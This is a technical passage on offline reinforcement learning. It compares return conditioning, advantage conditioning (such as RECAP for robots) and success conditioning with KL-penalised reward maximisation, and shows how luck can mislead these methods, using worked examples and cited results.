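A real network only approximates the formula and can give some probability to untried actions, especially when the target is unlike anything in the data. Even so, the Decision Transformer performed well without any penalty for unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because it has no estimated value function whose errors it could exploit.

### Labels that do not move

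Q-learning trains a network on targets that come partly from the network's own estimates. If its estimate for the far side of the courtyard is 3 points too high, the next update makes its estimate for the near side too high, and the one after that does the same for the depot. Training can become unstable when such updates are combined with function approximation (for instance, with a neural network) and data from a different policy, a combination researchers call the "deadly triad". In return conditioning, each label is a sum of rewards that the robot actually received, and it stays the same throughout training.

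Return labels also attach a delayed reward to every earlier step at once, whereas Q-learning passed the courier's reward back by only one step per trip. Chen and colleagues tested a harder case, in which an agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It earns a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and conservative Q-learning (CQL) 13.3%. Copying only the successful trajectories succeeded 95.1% of the time, so most of the advantage came from using the final outcome to interpret the early steps, rather than from the transformer.

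They found the same pattern with a simulated one-legged hopper. When they moved all the reward to the final step, CQL's score on the best of three datasets fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3. This is good evidence for using return labels when success becomes clear only at the end. Q-learning has much more information to learn from when rewards arrive throughout the task.

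Even when training is steady, the designer must still choose the network's settings and the target return. In supervised learning, people usually choose settings by measuring the network's error on data held back from training. Emmons and colleagues tried this on simulated kitchen tasks and found that settings with nearly the same held-back error differed by up to a factor of 1.4 in the return they achieved. They also tuned the target return for each task. Someone who has only a fixed dataset and can't run the policy has no reliable way to make either choice.

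### The 2021 comparisons

The Decision Transformer's original results on Atari video games used only 500,000 recorded steps per game, 1% of what another agent had experienced during its training. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional player.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
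| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The Decision Transformer and CQL each scored higher on two games. Chen and colleagues averaged only three training runs per game, and the Decision Transformer's Breakout score had a spread of 97.5 between runs, so its lead in that game is uncertain.

The second comparison used D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline learning. Three simulated bodies had to run or hop, with three datasets of different quality for each. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9 and plain copying 46.4. But Chen and colleagues had taken CQL's scores from its original paper. When Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on a corrected version of the data, it averaged 80.6 on the same nine datasets, ahead of the Decision Transformer.

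### How much the transformer contributes

Emmons and colleagues also tested whether return conditioning needed a transformer. They used an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, whose only inputs were the current state and the average reward per step it should collect from then on. It averaged 71.7 on the nine datasets, close to the Decision Transformer's 74.7. Rawat concludes from such results that conditioning on the return accounts for most of the performance.

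That conclusion fits the running and hopping tasks better than the Atari games, which Emmons and colleagues did not test. When Chen and colleagues cut the Decision Transformer's memory to one step, its score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout. They suggest that the recent past helps the network identify which of the many recorded policies it is imitating.

The choice of conditioning input can matter more than the choice of network. On mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, a small network tested by Emmons and colleagues averaged 25.6 when given a desired return, and the Decision Transformer averaged 19.8. The same small network averaged 53.5 when given the goal's location instead. This beat every other method they compared, although the IQL total for these mazes works out to a higher average of 63. To use the location, the designer has to know that the reward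 stands for reaching a place, which logged rewards alone don't show.

Copying only the best trips is even simpler and performs very well. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) trained a small network to copy the top 10% of trips in the nine D4RL datasets, with all reward moved to the end of each trip. The network averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer and 40.8 for CQL, with about half the Decision Transformer's parameters and a third of its training time. The researchers argue that when reward arrives only at the end, the return label does little more than mark trips as good or bad, so discarding the bad ones has much the same effect.

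Filtering works less well when data are scarce. In the Atari experiments, copying the best 10% of the data scored 2.5 at Pong, because filtering left too little to learn from. A trip with a low return still contains a lot of competent play, and a return-conditioned network can learn from it. Omori and colleagues found some sign of this. The Decision Transformer scored 72.9 when they trained it on the best trips alone, slightly less than when they trained it on all the trips.

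### One network, many levels

A return-conditioned network can perform at different levels, unlike a network that copies only the best trips. A game designer could therefore use the target return to set the skill of a computer opponent.

The first experiments gave evidence that one network can do this. Srivastava and colleagues asked a trained spacecraft-landing agent for a range of returns and found a correlation of about 0.98 between the requested and achieved returns, even though the later stages of training used mostly high-return episodes. Chen and colleagues got almost exactly the returns they asked for at Pong and on two of the simulated bodies. At Seaquest, they could ask for a higher return than the best in the data and get it. On other tasks, the achieved return follows the request much less closely.

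A network needs to be larger to represent policies for many levels of return. Emmons and colleagues got their best results with networks bigger than is usual in online reinforcement learning, and they attribute this to the number of different policies each network has to represent. Designing the network so that it can't easily ignore the requested return also helps. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they placed the command, which specifies the requested return, alongside the state as input. They got better results when they used the command to multiply signals inside the network, as did Kumar, Peng and Levine.

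Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that the Decision Transformer spends as much computation on the return, a single number, as on a detailed state description. They combine the return with the state or with the transformer's output, which leaves two tokens per step instead of three. Because a transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length, their version should take about 4/9 as long to run. It also scored higher than the Decision Transformer on a range of D4RL tasks, for example 94.2 against 86.8 on the best dataset for one of the running bodies.

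*Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) notes that researchers had scaled the Decision Transformer by 2022 to play the Atari suite with one set of weights. Waide and Lieck's version adds a memory that keeps learning while the policy runs. In a test that required repeating instructions after a delay, the agent could use information from 20 times further back than the transformer's own window.

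## The case for combining the two with a learned value estimate

A return label credits each action with everything that happened afterwards, including luck. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a choice between a 1% chance of 100 points and a guaranteed 10. A policy asked for 100 takes the 1% chance, which yields 1 point on average. To correct this, they train a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected return of each action. Training then penalises the policy when the critic's prediction for its action differs from the requested return. An alternative called ESPER labels each trip with the average return of similar trips.

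Advantage conditioning goes further and drops the return label. The learner uses the rewards to estimate how much better each recorded action was than usual, then trains the policy by supervised learning with that estimate as an input. To run the policy, the user asks for better-than-usual actions. Kumar, Peng and Levine tried this in 2019, and more recently it has become a common way to improve large robot models.

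Advocates of combining the two want a method that averages over outcomes, as reward maximisation does, and trains as steadily as return conditioning. It also removes the need to choose a target return. The policy is asked to do "better than usual" from its current state, so the request still makes sense after a trip has gone wrong.

### How RECAP works

The main example comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In November 2025, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, described a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then improved it on each task with a method called RECAP:

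1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns to predict the return-to-go from the images and the instruction.
3. The value network's estimates give each action an advantage, which a threshold turns into a positive or negative label.
4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input.

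The team can repeat these steps with the improved policy. They restart both networks from the pretrained versions each time because they found this useful for avoiding drift.

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one, so the return-to-go in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The value network divides the possible returns into 201 bins and gives each a probability, and its estimate is the average of the bins weighted by these probabilities. It trains on the returns that actually followed, so its targets stay fixed, like the labels in return conditioning. It estimates the value of the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy. Amin and colleagues accept that their approach is less optimal in principle, but they chose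 it because it was simple and reliable.

The estimated advantage when improving the policy on a task is

A = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

Suppose the value network predicts 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's attempts counted as positive. They lowered that share to about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy learned from demonstrations was reliable but slow. Human corrections always count as positive, whatever the value network estimates.

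### The improved policy and its exponent

Advantage conditioning adapts the formula for return conditioning, with the positive label, I, in place of the requested return. If π_ref is the policy that produced the data, the improved policy is

π̂(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × P(I | s, a)^β

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent β sets the strength of the improvement. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove that this policy is at least as good as π_ref if P(I | s, a) increases with the true advantage. Under π_ref, advantages average zero in every state. Shifting probability towards actions with higher advantages cannot make that average negative, so using the new policy for one step cannot lower the expected return. Nor can using it for the next step, and so on to the end.

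The formula seems to need a separate network for P(I | s, a), but Bayes' rule removes it. That probability is proportional to π_ref(a | s, I) / π_ref(a | s), so

π̂(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × [ π_ref(a | s, I) / π_ref(a | s) ]^β

Both terms are policies that supervised learning can fit. Setting β to 0 gives plain imitation, and setting it to 1 gives the policy conditioned on the positive label. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two.

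For example, suppose the courier's gate now sticks on three days in four. The courtyard returns 7 on a good day and 3 on a bad one, an average of 4, and the road always returns 5. The old controller took each route half the time, so the value of the depot is 4.5. When conditioned on a return of 7, a return-conditioned policy always enters the courtyard and averages 4, which is worse than the controller it learned from.

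To label the first move by its advantage, let the lookahead be one step, and let the robot see the gate from the near side of the courtyard. Entering has an estimated advantage of −1 + 8 − 4.5 = 2.5 if the gate is open and −1 + 4 − 4.5 = −1.5 if it is stuck. The road always gets 0.5. With a threshold of 0, all the road examples and a quarter of the courtyard examples are positive, which gives these policies:

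| β | Road | Courtyard | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 4.50 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4.80 |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 4.94 |

Robot models produce continuous movements, so they apply the exponent through classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. The network starts with random noise and moves it in small steps towards an action. Training hides the label from some examples (30% of them in RECAP), so the network learns to predict each small step with and without it. At run time, the step is

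(1 − β) × (prediction without the label) + β × (prediction with the positive label).

Frans and colleagues call this method CFGRL. Its practical benefit is that the user can change β without retraining. They compared it with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which weights imitation by advantage, as the last part of IQL does. Both methods used the same value function and the same type of action generator. CFGRL scored higher on 14 of 17 simulated tasks, tied on one and scored lower on two, although results often varied widely between runs.

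In theory, β should have no effect if the label depends only on the state and action, because the label's probability is then 0 or 1, and neither changes when raised to a positive power. Frans and colleagues used such a label and found that changing β could still improve performance, although raising it too far made policies worse. Amin and colleagues found that large values could also make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they relied mainly on the threshold and used β = 1 by default.

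### What the robots achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two robot arms with three kinds of task. The robot had 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts, or to make a double espresso on a commercial machine. It had 500 seconds for the harder laundry test, scored on button-up shirts, and 600 seconds to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box.

The most informative baseline is the same pretrained model after it was trained on demonstrations of the task but before it learned from its own attempts. Compared with this baseline, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on the harder laundry task and on espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the harder laundry task. On box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round of RECAP, then reached twice the starting level after the second.

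These gains come from both a new training method and new data. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained policies on the same data with AWR and with a version of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. On T-shirts and shorts, both policies completed far fewer items per hour than the one trained with RECAP. The AWR policy succeeded reasonably often but was slow. PPO needed a tight limit on each update to keep training stable.

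This is good evidence for advantage conditioning over AWR, though on only one task, and weaker evidence against policy gradients in general. PPO normally learns from new attempts by the current policy, which are hard to collect on real robots, and it needs action probabilities that this kind of model can only approximate.

Another experiment targeted one mistake, folding a shirt with its collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, where success required the collar to face up. According to the paper's main text, this result came from reinforcement learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists several hundred correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned from its own attempts alone.

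### The comparisons of 2026

Other groups soon built on RECAP. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with AWR and the paper's own method, RAMP, on one robot model. RAMP also gives the policy a prediction of how the scene will look a moment later. It beat the paper's version of RECAP by about 30 percentage points on packing boxes and making espresso, which suggests that a single positive or negative label leaves out a lot of useful information.

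RECAP also has little to learn from if the robot keeps trying the same thing. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar training loop an extra input that selects among styles of movement found in the demonstrations. The success rate rose by an average of 6.25 percentage points over four tasks, or about one more success in every 20 attempts.

A closer comparison found almost no difference between RECAP and a rival method. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained robots on deliberately induced mistakes and their corrections, using a continuous value label instead of a binary one. They compared this with a reproduction of RECAP on pouring water and folding a towel, using the same base model and equal amounts of recovery data. At the larger data size, RECAP succeeded on 75% of ordinary trials and RePO-VLA on 70%. When a person disturbed the robot, RECAP succeeded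 on 60% and RePO-VLA on 65%. Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so each gap is a single trial. Liufu and colleagues say that neither result shows that one method is better overall, and that they did not test RECAP's repeated collection of new attempts.

They also tested the effect of the value labels on towel folding. A policy trained on all the data without the labels succeeded 20% of the time, with or without disturbances. Adding the labels to the same data raised the success rate to 70% in both conditions.

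In October 2026, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, examined how errors enter the label and how strongly the policy responds to it. Their data for each task contained 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 with many failed attempts and retries. They gave each policy 30 trials per task:

| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data, no label | 50.0% | 3.3% |
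| RECAP-style label, given as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Label predicted directly, given as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Label predicted directly, fed into every layer that generates actions | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The method in the third row replaces the thresholded difference between two value estimates with a network that predicts the positive or negative label directly. On the bowls, the RECAP-style label missed 29% of the useful moments, and the directly predicted label missed 21%. The change in the last row makes the label harder for the policy to ignore. Wang, Qiu and colleagues caution that the results do not show that each change helps on its own. They also trained their label network separately for these tasks and did not test it on others.

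Developers can also combine advantage conditioning with AWR. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding competition, used AWR to train more often on good actions and a RECAP-style label to select good actions at run time. Its author calls the preference for such methods a subjective bet.

### Less luck, more reliance on the estimate

Advantage labels reduce the effect of luck because the value network averages over everything that happens after the lookahead ends. In the courier example, if the robot could not see the gate until the far side of the courtyard, the value of the near side would be 5 on every trip. Entering would always have an advantage of −1 + 5 − 4.5 = −0.5, so no courtyard trip would get a positive label.

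Luck within the lookahead still affects the label. During pretraining, Amin and colleagues extend the lookahead to the end of the episode, so the advantage is the actual return minus the expected return. *DistAL* (2026) also uses full-episode returns for its labels. These labels correct for how promising the situation was, but good luck later in the episode still raises them.

A strict threshold can make this worse. If the threshold is raised from 0 to 1 in the version with the visible gate, only courtyard trips on good days pass, which are one example in eight. A policy asked for positive actions then always enters the courtyard, and its average return is 4, below the controller's 4.5. *Value as Memory* (2026) states that the guarantee requires the probability of a positive label to increase with the advantage. It does not cover this case, because only the worse route ever gets a positive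 label.

Advantage conditioning also introduces errors that return labels do not have. If the value network fails to detect a stuck gate and estimates 8 on every trip, every courtyard example becomes positive. Liufu and colleagues found a similar problem in a separate network that estimates progress. Its output sometimes indicated progress after a physical failure, when, they point out, a scene can still look partly complete. A policy trained with these estimates was able to fold the towel in 50% of ordinary trials but only 20% of disturbed ones.

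A bad value estimate does less damage than in unprotected Q-learning. The policy still imitates recorded actions, so the main effect is that it imitates the wrong ones.

### The reward behind the label

The value network has to learn from a reward, so someone still has to specify one. In RECAP, people judge success, and the step penalty adds a preference for speed. RAMP uses the same kind of reward. *DistAL* computes rewards from distances between learned features of the robot's observations, so its designers have to choose features that reflect progress. The direct labels in *ALIGN* come from the time between two moments in a demonstration, assuming that later moments are closer to completion.

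Marking every human correction as positive specifies the goal in a second way, independent of the reward. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same rule to humanoid robots in shops. The rule helps a robot learn to recover from mistakes, but Amin and colleagues note that it assumes experts always correct well. An operator's clumsy or needlessly slow correction gets the same label as an excellent one.

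The success criterion also determines which faults the robot can unlearn. The robot learned to keep shirt collars face up when a face-down collar counted as a failure. For espresso, success meant finishing every step in time without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. A movement that scrapes the machine but saves two seconds can therefore still get a positive label.

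## How conditioning on success relates to reward maximisation

Return conditioning and advantage conditioning both start from recorded behaviour and make some of its actions more probable. A reward maximiser does the same if it has to stay close to an existing policy. For a single choice between actions, the two approaches differ only in how strongly they shift the probabilities, and repeating the weaker one reproduces the stronger. They differ in other ways over many steps or when chance affects the outcome.

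Success conditioning is the simplest case to compare. Every trajectory either succeeds or fails, and the policy learns to imitate the successful ones. This is return conditioning with two possible returns and a user who always asks for the higher one. Language model developers call one version rejection sampling. They have the model write many answers, then train it on the correct ones.

### Two nearly equal arms

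Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, illustrates the method with a bandit, a one-step problem named after slot machines, in which the agent picks one of several arms. Arm 1 succeeds 49.5% of the time and arm 2 succeeds 50.5% of the time. The policy that produced the data pulled each arm half the time, so 50.5% of its successes came from arm 2. A policy that imitates those successes therefore pulls arm 2 on 50.5% of tries, and its success rate is

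0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005.

The old policy's success rate was 0.5, and always pulling arm 2 would give 0.505, so success conditioning closes 1% of the gap between them. More data would not help, because this calculation already uses the exact success rates.

With success as the target, the formula for return conditioning becomes

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s),

where π₀ is the behaviour policy, π₊ is the policy that imitates its successes, and Q and V are probabilities of success under π₀. The ratio Q/V equals 1 plus the advantage divided by V. In the bandit it is 0.99 for one arm and 1.01 for the other, so the policy barely moves. If the arms succeeded 10% and 90% of the time, the same method would pull the better arm on 90% of tries and raise the success rate from 50% to 82%.

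### The constrained problem that imitation solves

Russo measures how much the choice of action matters in a state with a quantity called action-influence:

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / average of Q(s, a))²,

where the actions come from the behaviour policy. It is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001 for the nearly equal arms and (0.4/0.5)² = 0.64 for the unequal ones. It is zero wherever the behaviour policy always takes the same action.

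To measure how far the policy moves, Russo uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared relative change in the action probabilities:

χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(a | s) × (π₊(a | s)/π₀(a | s) − 1)².

In the bandit, each arm's probability changes by 1% of its old value, so the divergence is 0.01² = 0.0001. The success rate rises by 0.00005, which is also 0.0001 of its old value. Russo proves that this match is exact in every state:

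average advantage of π₊ / V(s) = χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = I(s).

Success conditioning is also the exact solution to an optimisation problem. Its policy, π₊, has the highest total advantage over the states that the old policy visits, among all policies whose chi-squared change is no larger than the action-influence when both are totalled over the states on successful trajectories. Methods that improve a policy while limiting how far it moves are called trust-region methods. Their designers normally choose the limit, but here the data determine it.

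The proof starts from the fact that the improvement is the average product of an action's relative change in probability and its relative advantage. If the average squared change is limited, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the improvement is largest when the changes are proportional to the relative advantages. Success conditioning makes each change equal to the action's relative advantage, so the average squared change exactly equals the limit.

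A total over the old policy's states does not account for the different states a new policy will visit. Russo shows that exact success conditioning still never makes a policy worse, because the value of each state rises by at least the fraction I(s). A developer can also estimate the improvement without new trials by comparing the two policies' action probabilities along the recorded successes. These results apply to a policy that fits the successes perfectly, and Russo leaves open how well the estimate works in large training runs with real networks.

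The theorem applies to ordinary returns if the designer rescales them to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. For the courier whose gate sticks on three days in four, suppose a return of 3 becomes 0 and a return of 7 becomes 1. The road, which returns 5, then counts as a success half the time, and the courtyard a quarter of the time. Conditioning on success shifts a policy that used both routes equally to taking the road on two trips in three, which raises its average return from 4.5 to 4.67. Asking for a return of 7 lowered the average to 4, because a strict threshold is only a proxy for average return and can favour a route that occasionally gets lucky.

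### Reward maximisation near a base policy

Developers who train language models to maximise a reward often penalise the model for moving away from where it started. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write this objective as

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's own outputs. The policy that maximises the objective is

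π*(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is called the temperature, and lowering it strengthens the optimisation.

If each arm's reward in the bandit is its success rate, a temperature of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the better arm by e^(0.01/0.01), or about 2.7, so the policy pulls that arm 73% of the time. Success conditioning can also favour the better arm this strongly if we repeatedly collect new data with the improved policy and condition again. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) shows that after k rounds, each arm's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the kth power of its success rate.

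| Method | Share of pulls on the better arm | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Success conditioning, 1 round | 50.5% | 1% |
| KL penalty, temperature 0.1 | 52.5% | 5% |
| KL penalty, temperature 0.01 | 73.1% | 46% |
| Success conditioning, 50 rounds | 73.1% | 46% |
| Success conditioning, 230 rounds | 99.0% | 98% |

k rounds of success conditioning give exactly the KL-penalised solution at temperature 1/k, with the logarithm of the success rate as the reward, because a success rate to the power k is e^(k × log of the success rate). In a one-step problem, success conditioning is therefore a mild form of reward maximisation.

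This exact match does not extend to longer tasks, where each round changes what the policy does later and so changes the Q-values. Brun and Sun prove that, under mild conditions on the problem, repeated success conditioning still converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. In the single-step case, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best value grows at most like log(1/ε). For long tasks with discounted rewards, their bound is a power of 1/ε that can be very large, while dynamic programming needs only about log(1/ε) steps. These bounds describe the worst case, so typical problems may need far fewer rounds.

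### REINFORCE as success conditioning with fresh data

REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failures contribute nothing to its gradient, so it too learns only from successes. If ρ is the success rate, Russo's comparison of the two gradients comes down to

average of ∇ log π over successful trajectories = ∇ρ / ρ,

where ∇ log π is summed over a trajectory's actions. The left side is the direction in which imitation training moves the policy, and ∇ρ is the direction in which REINFORCE moves it. They differ only in length, which the learning rate can absorb.

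The equality holds only while the policy being trained is the one that produced the data. After one update, REINFORCE collects new trajectories and recalculates the direction. Success conditioning keeps training on the old successes, so it stops at π₊. In the bandit, π₊ chooses the better arm with probability 50.5%, whereas REINFORCE would keep going towards 100%.

Reusing trajectories helps in practice because generating and checking them often takes far more resources than training on them. A policy gradient method that reuses old trajectories has to correct for how the policy has changed since it generated them. Russo points out that success conditioning needs no such correction, because the old trajectories define its target policy.

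The difference in length matters when a model trains on many problems at once. Suppose two of its eight attempts at a problem succeed. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, point out that REINFORCE divides the summed gradients of the two successes by eight, while a method that averages over successes, as imitation does, divides by two. Imitation therefore gives more weight than REINFORCE to problems on which success is rare.

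Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what each rule maximises, where p is the model's chance of solving a problem. REINFORCE maximises the average of p, rejection sampling approximately maximises the average of log p, and GRPO approximately maximises the average of arcsin √p. Under the log p objective, the gradient of p for a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets 50 times as much weight as for one it solves half the time. The ratio is about five under arcsin √p and one under p.

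For a single problem, all three objectives have the same best policy, which is to always answer correctly. Davis and Recht see no reason in principle to prefer anything over plain p, and expect the best choice to depend on the task. Tajwar and colleagues found a practical benefit from moving towards the logarithm. Their method did at least as well as GRPO in every setting they tried, and was up to 20 times as efficient at turning extra attempts at test time into solved problems.

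### Reward as evidence

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution and multiplies each possibility by how well it fits the evidence. The KL-penalised solution has this form. The base model π₀ is the prior, and e^(r/β) is the weight of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising the penalised reward is the same as moving the policy towards this updated distribution, because

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*),

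and the first term on the right does not depend on π. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole trajectories.

Success conditioning treats success as certain evidence, so it multiplies the probability of each failure by 0 and of each success by 1, then rescales. Suppose a language model solves a problem 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. KL-penalised reward maximisation with a temperature of 0.25 multiplies the odds of success by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the success rate to 86%. As the temperature approaches 0, the KL-penalised solution approaches the distribution of the model's own correct answers, which is the distribution that success conditioning imitates.

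If this model imitated its correct answers perfectly, the same method that closed 1% of the gap in the bandit could therefore bring it to 100% in one round, because the answer's text alone determines whether it is correct, and each token the model chooses is added to that text. In the bandit, by contrast, half of all tries fail whatever the agent does. Real models fall short of 100% because they imitate imperfectly and have to answer new problems.

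Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy for a text reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, few people would want a model that always wrote the same thing. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. This is too strong as a general criticism of maximising reward, because in some tasks, such as choosing a courier's route, it is fine to always pick the best option. They acknowledge that their account does not explain some regularities in training, such as the roughly linear relation between average reward and the square root of the KL divergence.

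### Optimism about chance

Researchers have applied the same reading to planning and control, where it is called control as inference. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) gives each step a variable for whether the step was "optimal", and the probability that it was is proportional to e^reward. Given that every step was optimal, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to its original probability times e^return. This is the formula Kumar, Peng and Levine used for return conditioning, with λ set to 1.

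When nothing happens by chance, a policy that follows this distribution trades off return against variety in its actions. Random environments cause a problem, because the weight e^return applies to lucky events as well as to good decisions. For the courier with the unreliable gate and a base policy that uses each route equally, the weights are:

| Route | Average of e^return | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|
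| Road | e⁵ ≈ 148 | 34% |
| Courtyard | 0.25 × e⁷ + 0.75 × e³ ≈ 289 | 66% |

The policy prefers the courtyard even though the courtyard's average return is 4 and the road's is 5. Under the conditioned distribution, the gate is open on 95% of courtyard trips, but it actually opens on 25% of days. Levine describes this as an agent that assumes it can influence the environment. Such an agent takes a serious risk if there is some chance of a very high reward.

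Levine's remedy is to keep the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the policy change. The value of an action then becomes

Q(s, a) = r + E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ e^Q(s, a).

This is the Bellman equation with a softer version of the maximum, so it again averages over chance outcomes. The courier now compares e⁵ with e⁴ and takes the road 73% of the time.

Plain success conditioning avoids this optimism because it has only two outcomes. An action's weight is its probability of success, so an action that rarely succeeds cannot outweigh a more reliable one. But the method is still weak because it includes luck. Applying the bandit's temperature of 0.01 to whole trajectories, including their wins and losses, puts nearly all the weight on wins and gives the better arm 50.5%, the same as under success conditioning. Reaching 73% requires a learner that averages over luck before optimising,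 which usually means estimating values.

### Strength, rare actions and fresh data

In practice, the methods still differ in who sets the strength of the optimisation, how they treat rare actions and whether they refresh their data.

With a KL penalty, the designer controls the strength of optimisation through the temperature. In practice, the length of training often matters as much. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved the same distance from the original policy. With success conditioning, the strength depends on the data, unless the designer repeats the process or changes the definition of success. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a post about decision transformers that retrain on their own trajectories, compares several definitions. Asking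 for a fixed return creates no further pressure to improve once the policy reaches it. Asking for a percentile of past returns, such as the 95th, raises the target as the policy improves. Weighting trajectories by e^return is the most aggressive, because a very high return can make an otherwise rare trajectory likely.

Chi-squared limits are much stricter than KL limits about rare actions. Suppose the old policy took an action once in 10,000 times. A chi-squared limit of 1 lets the new policy take it at most 1% of the time, while a KL limit of 1 allows about 16%. If the action is 100 times rarer, the caps fall to 0.1% and about 10%. This strictness makes chi-squared limits a possible defence against reward hacking, but it can also prevent the policy from adopting an excellent action that is rare in the data. Neither limit stops the policy from abandoning an action that never works. The trust-region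 method TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so it does penalise dropping actions.

Refreshing the data lets small improvements build up, but it can make a policy worse when the policy serves several goals and learns from relabelled attempts. Suppose the left corridor leads to door A 60% of the time and to door B otherwise, while the right corridor leads to B 60% of the time and to A otherwise. A robot that always goes left when asked for A, and right when asked for B, succeeds 60% of the time. Its designer pools equal numbers of trips from the two requests, labels each trip with the door it reached and trains the robot to imitate them. Of the trips that reached A, 60% went left, so the retrained robot goes left 60% of the time when asked for A. It now succeeds 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

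*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) explains such losses by splitting the method into two steps. The first averages the policies for all the goals, and the second improves that average for each goal. The second step always helps, but the averaging can do more harm than the second step makes up for, and in some problems repeating both steps makes the policy steadily worse. Russo's guarantee still holds because it compares the new policy with the pooled behaviour, which reached A only half the time, and not with how the robot behaved before its designer pooled the data.

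## Telling skill from luck in random environments

The two-door robot got worse because its corridors did not always lead to the intended door. If the left corridor had always led to A, every recorded trip to A would have gone left, and the retrained robot would have gone left too. Instead, some of the trips to A were mistakes that turned out well by chance, and the robot learned to repeat them.

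Any recorded return can mix skill and luck in this way. A return-conditioned policy imitates only the trips with the requested return, and the unlucky trips that began with the same action have a different label. Rawat notes that asking for a high return therefore favours actions with very good best outcomes over actions with a high average return.

### A sure point and two gambles

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a one-step game that has three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two give random rewards that are negative on average. The policy that produced the data chose each action a third of the time.

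The milder gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so its losses must average −6. The other gamble never pays exactly 1. Of the recorded games that paid 1, two-thirds therefore used the sure action and one-third used the milder gamble. A policy asked for a return of 1 copies these shares, and its average return is

−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17.

When asked for a return of 1, the policy gets a negative return on average, even though one action always gives 1. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact shares. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of this game, its best average return for any target was −0.02. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) earned 1.0 on the same data.

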